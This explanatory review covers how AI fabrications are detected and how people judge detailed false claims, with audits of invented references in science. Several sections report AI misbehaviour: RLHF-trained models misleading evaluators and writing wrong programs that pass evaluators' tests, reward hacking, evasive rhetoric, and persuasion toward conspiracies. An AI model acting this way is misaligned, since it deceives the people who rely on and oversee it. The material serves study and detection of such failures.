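If the study is invented and twenty sample sizes are equally plausible, two independent answers about its sample size agree 20 × 0.05², or 5 percent, of the time. If the study is real and the model gives the correct number 90 percent of the time, they agree at least 81 percent of the time. Within the report, the sample size is consistent whether the study is real or invented.

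The clerk can also ask about the journal, the year and the schools. If the model makes up these details anew each time, every additional detail is another chance for its answers to differ, so the detail that makes a fabrication convincing also makes it easier to expose. This works only if the input does not already contain the answer. Asking "Did 1,240 pupils take part?" puts the number back into the input, and asking in the original conversation leaves the whole report there.

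Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a general test. They had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write encyclopedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. The method then has three steps:

1. The same prompt goes to the model another 20 times, with more randomness in the choice of words.
2. A program compares each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 new passages. In one version, it asks a language model whether the new passage supports the sentence, and records 0 for yes and 1 for no.
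3. The average of the 20 results is the sentence's score. A score near 1 means that hardly any of the new passages support the sentence.

Manakul and colleagues use two unfinished sentences to illustrate why repeated questions should expose false detail. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will almost always continue with "footballer", because that fact appeared many times in its training data. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so each new attempt may produce a different one. People who checked the 1,908 sentences GPT-3 had written found that 73 percent were at least partly inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT identified these sentences better than methods that used the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words.

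Different wording can make answers look as if they disagree when they don't. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in papers from 2023 and 2024, deals with this by comparing meanings. A program groups the answers so that two belong together if each implies the other. "The study covered 1,240 pupils" and "1,240 children took part" count as the same answer. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is

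H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Suppose the clerk asks the model ten times which journal published the study. If all ten answers name the same journal, H is 0. If four name one journal, three another, two a third and one a fourth, H is about 1.28. If all ten name different journals, H reaches its maximum of about 2.30. A higher H gives more reason to suspect that the model is guessing.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied repeated questioning to invented references in computer science. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask them open questions rather than yes-or-no ones. They gave each model a title it had produced earlier and asked, in three separate sessions, who wrote the paper. The same model then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped. For one title, a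 survey of communication complexity, the model gave entirely different authors in two of the sessions.

The researchers also asked directly whether the paper existed, ten times for each version of the question. They compared the methods using the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

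For references from GPT-4, the strongest model, the interview method of asking for the authors was no better than asking outright (an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.89 for the simplest direct question). The interview method did better with ChatGPT and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. Combining the two methods worked best for every model, but none of the methods worked well with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

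The method also flags some genuine references, because a model can produce a real paper's title without being able to reproduce its authors. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and note that checking a publication index would be more accurate. For references, asking again is mainly useful for studying fabrication, but it could be more valuable for claims that no index covers.

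Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy on consecutive fabrications. Fabrications that directly followed another one scored 28 to 34 percent lower on average than those that began a run, and they were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that the supporting falsehoods, which make up most of a coherent fabrication, are harder to detect than the first one.

The low entropy scores could come partly from other answers omitting a claim, rather than from the model repeating the same falsehood. A program compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and recorded whether each answer implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a detail is so particular that none of the other answers mentions it, all 25 results are "neither", and the entropy is 0. The version of SelfCheckGPT described above would treat the omission as a lack of support and flag the claim,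 though it would also flag a true but obscure detail. Asking about the detail directly, as Agrawal and colleagues did, forces the model to give an answer that can be compared.

### Falsehoods that come back every time

Asking a model the same question again shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time, two of its answers will agree at least 81 percent of the time, just as they would for a correct answer it gave equally often. Answers from separate sessions are like Lewis's witnesses in that they cannot copy one another, but they all draw on what the model learned from the same source.

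Agrawal and colleagues found this problem in GPT-4, which had invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, GPT-4 each time named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title about exploratory data analysis, GPT-4 named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject, in two of three sessions.

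In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference such associations make. They asked two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for the parents, spouses and birth dates of thousands of people, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. To measure this dependence, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model produces its answer and recorded how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. They classed an error as *associated* if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise.

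In their introductory examples, a model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may complete "was born in the city of" with "Portland", which has no particular connection with her. A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is also wrong, but its answer reflects a strong connection between Obama and that city.

The researchers took 200 answers of each type, had the model answer each question five more times, and scored how consistent the answers were. For Llama, the scores separated true answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62. The figures for Mistral were almost the same. If the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a checker who accepts wrongly flagging 10 percent of true answers would catch about 55 percent of false answers at an AUROC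 of 0.84, and about 20 percent at 0.62.

Only 16 percent of Llama's wrong answers were associated errors, so asking again would still help with most of them. But the share was about 1 percent for people with the least-read Wikipedia pages and nearly 30 percent for those with the most-read pages. An invented study by two unknown researchers is probably more like the first case, and an invented paper by a famous scientist more like the second. This is an extrapolation, since Cheang and colleagues tested single facts in two small models, not sets of details that support each other.

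Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Hallucinations* by varying the format of each question instead of repeating it unchanged. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and, for example, changed the order of the options. For each question, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen formats would produce the same answer, and they counted the answer as consistent if that chance was at least 80 percent. The calculation is the sum of squares from the clerk's example, with a change of format in place of a fresh session.

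On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changing the format changed models' answers to more than half of the questions but hardly affected their overall accuracy. When asked about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B gave different answers depending on the order of the options. A further-trained version of the model always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary accuracy test would count both models as making the same mistake, but only the first would look unreliable to someone who asked again with the options reordered.

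On TruthfulQA, another set of questions, errors were instead mostly consistent. TruthfulQA tests for common human misconceptions. Such errors are hard to catch because a reader may share the misconception and repeating the question is unlikely to change the model's answer.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the usual detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". A detector that looks for disagreement can therefore miss errors that a model repeats, and it would also flag many answers that happened to be right. Accuracy on the two question sets was around 25 to 30 percent, but the models gave consistently correct answers to only 15 to 20 percent of the questions.

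### When the model reasons first

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this prevented most of the errors, but it also means that the final answer comes with a page of supporting text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how written reasoning affects error detectors. The first experiment compared answers to multiple-choice science questions with and without reasoning, and used the probability of the chosen answer to detect mistakes. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B assigned higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 90.5 to 97.7 percent, but the AUROC for detecting its mistakes fell from 0.86 to 0.77.

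Their main experiment combined eight detectors with four models, three ways of prompting for reasoning, four sets of tasks and two ways of judging the answers, for a total of 768 settings. Detection tended to get worse, doing so in 440 of the settings, or 57 percent.

In one example, researchers asked a model to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted for reasoning, the model gave a wrong answer with a remark that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. The certainty rating it gave when asked rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some warning, because the right film, *The Kentuckian*, came up in 3 of 15 new answers with one detector and 1 of 20 with another. But a clerk who asked only two or three times could easily have missed it.

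Cheng and colleagues judge that detectors based on repeated answers hold up better than those that ask the model about its own work, but their results only partly support this. A version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a separate program to look for contradictions did worse with reasoning in 56 of its 96 settings, and the version that uses a language model to make the comparison did worse in 68.

Fewer errors can get through even when detection gets worse. In the science test, reasoning cut the share of wrong answers from 9.5 to 2.3 percent. Even if a detector had caught half of the errors before and none afterwards, fewer would have reached the reader. Worse detection matters more to a reviewer who has to decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

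### Looking for a signal other than disagreement

Comparing answers can't reveal consistent errors, so some researchers look inside the model instead, with mixed results so far. Cheang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activity, and the best of them separated unassociated errors from true answers with an AUROC of 0.93. For associated errors the figure was 0.69, only slightly better than asking again. They also tried to train the model to decline questions that it would get wrong. When they trained on each type of error separately, this worked for 82 percent of unassociated errors but only 33 percent of associated ones. They attribute the difference to the model arriving at an associated error by much the same internal process as it does at a fact.

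Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call errors that a model repeats with high confidence *stubborn*. They think these errors differ from well-established facts, but that the difference shows only when someone disturbs the model. They hypothesise that a model learns a well-established fact from many different contexts, so its answer does not depend on exact conditions, while a stubborn error comes from memorising a few odd or noisy examples.

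To test an answer, their method calculates its gradient, the adjustment to the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. It then adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again. If the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction a lot, the answer gets a high score, which marks it as suspect. In a separate check of the hypothesis, stubborn errors were on average 2.5 times as sensitive as facts to small changes in the parameters. The researchers report that the method beats both semantic entropy and detectors that read the model's undisturbed internal activity. However, the explanation may not cover every consistent error, since a common misconception, for example, may also appear in many different contexts.

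Another approach compares the model with something outside it. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model's answers to learn which internal signals in a smaller model go with words the larger one would also have chosen. After that, the method can score a single answer from the smaller model's signals alone, without asking again. The signals added useful information on programming and medical questions, but the results in mathematics were less clear. Because the larger model is the standard for comparison, a falsehood that both models have learned will look normal.

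Both methods require access to a model's internal activity, and Liew and colleagues' method also requires access to its parameters. The council's clerk, who uses a commercial chatbot through a website, has neither, but can ask the chatbot again and look up the study.

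## Experiments on people: how supporting detail affects judgement of false claims

Most readers of the council's report won't question the chatbot again or look up the Halvorsen and Pryce study, so they will judge the study by how it reads. Psychologists tested how detail affects such judgements long before chatbots existed, often by asking volunteers to act as jurors.

### Trivial details in testimony

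In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) ran two experiments in which volunteers read about a court case, one involving a car that hit a pedestrian and the other a robbery and murder. Eyewitnesses for the two sides contradicted each other, and the researchers varied how much detail the witnesses gave. The amount of detail affected how credible the witnesses seemed and how the volunteers judged the case. Some volunteers inferred that a witness who gave more detail also remembered the offender better.

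In an experiment published in 1989, Bell and Loftus tested how detail in testimony affects mock jurors' verdicts. A prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and a defence witness said it was someone else. In one version, the defence witness remembered the culprit dropping "a few store items". In the other, the items were "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". Bell reports in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* that when the prosecution witness admitted she could not remember the items, 47 percent of the jurors voted guilty after the vague version and 6 percent after the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the extra detail had no statistically significant effect.

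The jurors seem to have treated the Diet Pepsi detail as evidence of which witness had the better memory for faces. That inference may be wrong. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly remembered peripheral details less accurately than people who did not.

Later results are mixed. In *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) gave 283 psychology students a summary of a shop robbery and the trial that followed. Students rated a witness more favourably for giving details when the opposing witness gave none, whether the details were typical or unusual. But Bell also reports four studies from 1994 in which minor details had no significant effect on people's perceived honesty.

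In all the trials described here, jurors had to choose between two witnesses who disagreed. A councillor has only one report, with no rival account to make its details stand out. The researchers also measured which witness people believed, not whether they could tell a true account from a false one.

### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia allows a more direct test because its editors have already identified some articles as hoaxes. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) chose 64 hoax articles that had lasted at least a month and attracted at least five views a day. They matched these with 64 real articles of similar length and appearance to make 320 pairs, each with one hoax and one real article. Ten online workers judged which article in each pair was the hoax, without searching the web or following links.

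Workers were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the hoaxes, they picked out "Burger King Stunners" about 96 percent of the time but "TV5 (Malaysia)" only 33 percent, so most of them thought the real article beside it was the fake.

Length and formatting misled the workers, who tended to suspect the shorter article although the hoax was more often the longer one. They also tended to suspect articles with fewer links to other Wikipedia pages. The third of hoaxes that were hardest to recognise were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. However, Kumar and colleagues did not lengthen or shorten any articles, so the longer hoaxes may also have been better in other ways.

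A computer program that the researchers had trained on other articles got 86 percent of the same pairs right. When it could use only length, links and formatting, it got 47 percent, no better than chance. That was to be expected, because the researchers had matched the articles on those features. The workers' 66 percent therefore probably came from what the articles said. The program's advantage came from information outside the article:

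- *The author's history.* Most real articles came from established editors, whereas a quarter of successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old.
- *Earlier mentions.* Other Wikipedia articles had already mentioned the subjects of 60 percent of real articles, but only 40 percent of successful hoaxes.
- *Links among related articles.* The pages that a real article links to are more likely to link to one another.

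The last of these is also a kind of coherence, but it depends on pages other people wrote. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it is easy to make an article look realistic on the surface, but that "creating a realistic network fingerprint is hard".

Some hoaxers apparently also tried to create outside support. Among successful hoaxes that other articles had mentioned beforehand, 24 percent were first mentioned less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5 percent for real articles. Anonymous users added 45 percent of the first mentions of these hoaxes, compared with 19 percent for real articles. The researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers. If so, a reader who followed a link to such a mention would seem to be checking an outside source, but the same person would have written both the mention and the hoax.

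### Ten years of invented Russian history

One of Wikipedia's largest hoaxes involved more than 200 interlinked articles on its Chinese edition. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor who called herself Zhemao wrote about medieval Russia, including a silver mine at Kashin and the dealings of the princes of Tver with the dukes of Moscow. She could not read Russian, so she used translation software and made up what it left unclear. She later said that new articles filled gaps in her earlier inventions, and quoted a saying that defending one lie takes more lies. Zhang and colleagues' snowballing models similarly added false claims to support an earlier one within a single answer.

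Zhemao also claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to make it seem that other people supported her. In early 2022, another editor gave her an award for her work. Editors usually checked that an article had proper sources and no obvious plagiarism, but did not check whether obscure sources supported the text.

The novelist Yifan exposed her in June 2022. He had found the article on the silver mine while researching a book and was interested in its details about soil and refining. He then saw that the corresponding Russian Wikipedia articles were much shorter or did not exist. A reference for medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mining. Russian speakers he asked for help found that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist.

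The details that made the articles convincing also gave Yifan something to look up, and once somebody checked the articles against outside sources, the fabrications were quickly exposed. Repair took longer. Volunteers had to review Zhemao's edits to more than 300 articles, sometimes with expert help, and were still working a month later. The case does not establish that the articles went undetected for so long because they were linked to each other. Their obscure subject, the language barrier or her false credentials could each have been enough to prevent detection.

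### Explanations for false headlines

Experiments with AI text can compare a false claim on its own with the same claim plus supporting detail. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could revise their ratings. About half saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. For about half the headlines, the verdict was wrong and any explanation supported it.

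An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the detailed results. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The effect was weaker when an explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it would not have established the verdict even if it were true. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with these explanations than with logically valid ones. However, checking the logic would not expose a false explanation that is logically valid.

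Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This difference may come mostly from the limits of the rating scale rather than from the explanations themselves. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one.

The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the results do not show how persuasive a typical AI error is. The explanations also added new claims to the support they gave, and either could have caused the effect. The published version covers only the headlines, but the 2024 version also included trivia questions, and one of its examples shows that a false explanation can get past a check. Flight recorders are bright orange, but the 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true,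 with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint, and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

### When readers can see the sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when people can also read source material. Their 80 participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were false. One group saw only the claims. With each claim, the other four groups saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, both the passages and the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

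ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly, depending on whether the explanation's verdict was right.

| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
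| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people with the explanation did about as well as people with the passages (74 and 73 percent) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help at all. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

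People who saw only the explanation and correctly rejected it most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7 percent of cases). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then stated that Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes, but a coherent fabrication contains no such contradiction to notice.

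### Training for approval

Developers train models partly on people's preferences, so a tendency to believe well-supported falsehoods could affect what models learn to write. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either earlier evaluations of similar answers or general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

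The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted: before → after | Judgements in error: before → after |
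|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier evaluations | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the first kind of training, readers chose the wrong one of two answers more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues examined how training had changed the answers. Before training, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments often contradicted themselves. In one case it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its evidence more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.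 Wrong programs became harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones usually failed the first.

This is the closest these experiments come to showing that people accept more wrong answers as the answers become more coherent. But several things changed at once, and the researchers did not measure how much each contributed. The conditions also favoured the model, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which few people can read in three minutes.

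The training has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the version on ICLR's blog, they add that they do not dispute the general idea that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Evaluators did accept more of the retrained models' wrong answers, but the study no longer gives good evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

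*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training for approval made answers more misleading. After training, more than 80 percent of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a test with a marketplace scenario, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and selective truths. These results cover only ratings and wording, so they don't show whether readers came to believe anything false.

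### Persuasion by volume of facts

The largest experiments concern political argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The researchers attribute these gains to the models finding and using information quickly. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion made the claims less accurate.

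This does not mean that the false claims persuaded participants. They may have changed position because of the true claims, or because of the sheer number of claims, true or false. The experiments also measured opinions on political issues, and people can change those opinions without accepting a particular falsehood.

Research on newer models suggests that AI remains persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, successful amateur persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI could outdo the experts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories. Earlier experiments had found that chatbots could also talk people out of them. If a model can argue persuasively for either side, a reader who finds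 its argument persuasive has learned little about which side is right.

### Believing more or checking less

Supporting detail could mislead people by making a claim seem more likely, or by making them feel they don't need to check it. These problems need different remedies. A councillor who finds the report too convincing needs better evidence, but if they stopped checking because of its reference list, somebody should be required to look up the references.

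Most of the experiments tested only whether people believed the claims. The mock jurors and the workers comparing Wikipedia articles could not consult anything else, and Danry and colleagues gave their participants no sources. Wen and colleagues also measured effort. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the retrained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet accepted more of the incorrect programs. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was retrained, so little can be learned from their times.

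Si and colleagues found something similar. People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, about the same as people who had only the passages, so the explanation did not lead them to skip the reading. When the explanation was wrong, they were still less accurate (43 percent, against 54 percent for people with only the passages), though with 16 people in each group this difference could be chance.

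The best hint that detail reduces checking comes from a study of Wikipedia editors who review new articles. Unlike the workers in the experiment, these editors can search the web and follow references. The hoaxes they caught straight away had a median of 0 links to other Wikipedia articles, while successful hoaxes had a median of 11, close to the 12 in real articles. Real articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes had only 3. Kumar and colleagues infer that editors rely heavily on appearance. But someone who formats a hoax carefully may also invent more believable facts, so this is weak evidence that good formatting made the editors check less. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give people the same false claim with and without supporting detail, let them look things up, and record how often they did.

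### Does mutual support matter by itself?

None of these experiments keeps the number of false statements fixed while changing only whether they support one another. Danry and colleagues' explanations added statements, the successful Wikipedia hoaxes were longer than real articles, and Wen and colleagues did not count the false statements in each answer. A suitable experiment might give two groups reports with ten false statements each, all about the Halvorsen and Pryce study in one report and spread over unrelated subjects in the other.

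In *Effects of Inconsistent Eyewitness Statements on Mock-Jurors' Evaluations of the Eyewitness*, Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) showed 100 students a video of a bank robbery witness under questioning. When the witness gave inconsistent accounts, students found the testimony less credible and the defendant less culpable, even if the inconsistency concerned a peripheral detail. Inconsistency about central details also led to fewer convictions.

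Extra detail may not fully make up for inconsistency. Jurors distrust witnesses who become more confident between the crime and the trial. Iida, Itsukushima and Mah found that even a very detailed justification related to the criminal did not fully restore these witnesses' credibility.

These studies show that people believe inconsistent accounts less, but not that false statements become more believable when they support one another. Statements can also be unrelated, and ten unrelated falsehoods might be just as believable as ten that support one another.

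### Sources, time, expertise and warnings

Access to sources has the clearest benefit. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who read a wrong explanation were right 35 percent of the time, while those who read the Wikipedia passages instead were right 54 percent. Reading both raised accuracy only to 43 percent, which was not a statistically significant gain. Arguments for both sides, which resemble a short debate, raised it to 56 percent but made people less accurate when the explanation was right, because the second argument gave them a reason to doubt a correct answer.

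More time does not seem to help unless people have something to check. Si and colleagues set no time limit and found almost no relationship overall between time spent and accuracy. Among people who saw only the explanation, longer times were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54), perhaps because harder claims took longer. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their results do not show how many more errors evaluators would have caught with an hour.

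The evidence on expertise is also thin. Danry and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. But people who say they know a topic well may not be experts in it, and the Russian speakers who helped Yifan could make checks that he could not.

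These experiments also did not compare people who were warned with people who were not. The workers in the Wikipedia experiment knew that one article in each pair was a hoax, a stronger warning than most readers get, and still chose wrongly a third of the time.

People do much better when they have experience, a reason for suspicion and the freedom to look things up. Of the 21,218 Wikipedia hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied, editors flagged 90 percent within an hour of first reviewing them, and only about 1 percent lasted more than a year. These figures leave out undiscovered hoaxes, and many of those editors caught at once were crude. A hoax that got through its first day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month.

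## Fake references in science and medicine: prompted tests and audits of published papers

Some researchers test models by asking for references and looking up each one in an index to see whether the paper exists. Others check the references in published papers, which shows how many invented ones got past authors, reviewers and editors.

### Asking models for references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and then tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 percent of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4. *High rates of fabricated and inaccurate references in ChatGPT-generated medical content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examined the references in short medical papers written by ChatGPT. The chatbot had invented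 47 percent of them. Another 46 percent were real papers with some details wrong, and only 7 percent were real and accurate.

In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) took 11 published reviews of research on shoulder injuries. They gave three models the human reviewers' criteria and asked for papers that met them. The share of hallucinated references was 39.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 28.6 percent for GPT-4 and 91.4 percent for Google's Bard. The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so these figures may include some real papers that the models cited very badly.

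Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It invented 35 of its 176 references (19.9 percent). The rate was 6 percent for major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28 percent for binge eating disorder and 29 percent for body dysmorphic disorder. Some of the invented references had a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper, that led to a real paper on an unrelated subject, so a reader who checked only that the link opened a real paper would have missed the fabrication.

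These rates describe models that are now old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. When they repeated Walters and Wilder's test, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. They class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. The original rate was 55 percent, so the rate on that trend could still be as high as 11 percent, and some models still invent references. Queen and Zou class made-up names of software packages and hallucinations about niche subjects as only "weakened".

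The wording of the request matters too. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that a model required to supply references may invent them where it would otherwise give none.

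Readers of the research literature will see these improvements late. According to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), 68.7 percent of the comparative model evaluations published in 2026 tested models that were at least a year old. A high rate of invented references reported in a new paper may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

### Two audits with very different totals

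Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and the rest were journal articles. The method had four steps:

1. A program looked for each reference's title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. It found 95.1 percent of them.
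2. GPT-4o mini removed references to things other than academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54 percent.
4. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar.

A reference that still matches nothing may be real but obscure, or a program may have misread its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how many references were invented from the change in the unmatched share, without labeling individual references as fake. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose. They counted the excess over the earlier level as invented references.

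| Repository | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trends up to August continued through December. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But rates were higher in fields whose authors seem to use AI more for writing, and in individual papers that read more like AI text, as expected if language models caused most of the rise.

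Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They searched nearly 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made freely available between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. The share of papers containing a fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

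Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years, so Zhao and colleagues' wider coverage is not the main reason the two totals differ.

A more likely reason is that the groups checked different kinds of references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. That excluded 23 percent of the references, or about 28 million. An invented paper has no such number, so a fake could enter the audit only with a made-up number or another paper's. The audit therefore probably left out most fakes. If only 0.3 percent of the excluded references were invented, they would add about 85,000 to the count.

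The two groups also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues identified particular references and used AI to separate fakes from real references with harmless differences, such as an abbreviated title. Their count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without deciding which references were fake. That total is more useful for judging the size of the problem, but an editor can't use it to correct individual papers.

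### Why fakes increased while models improved

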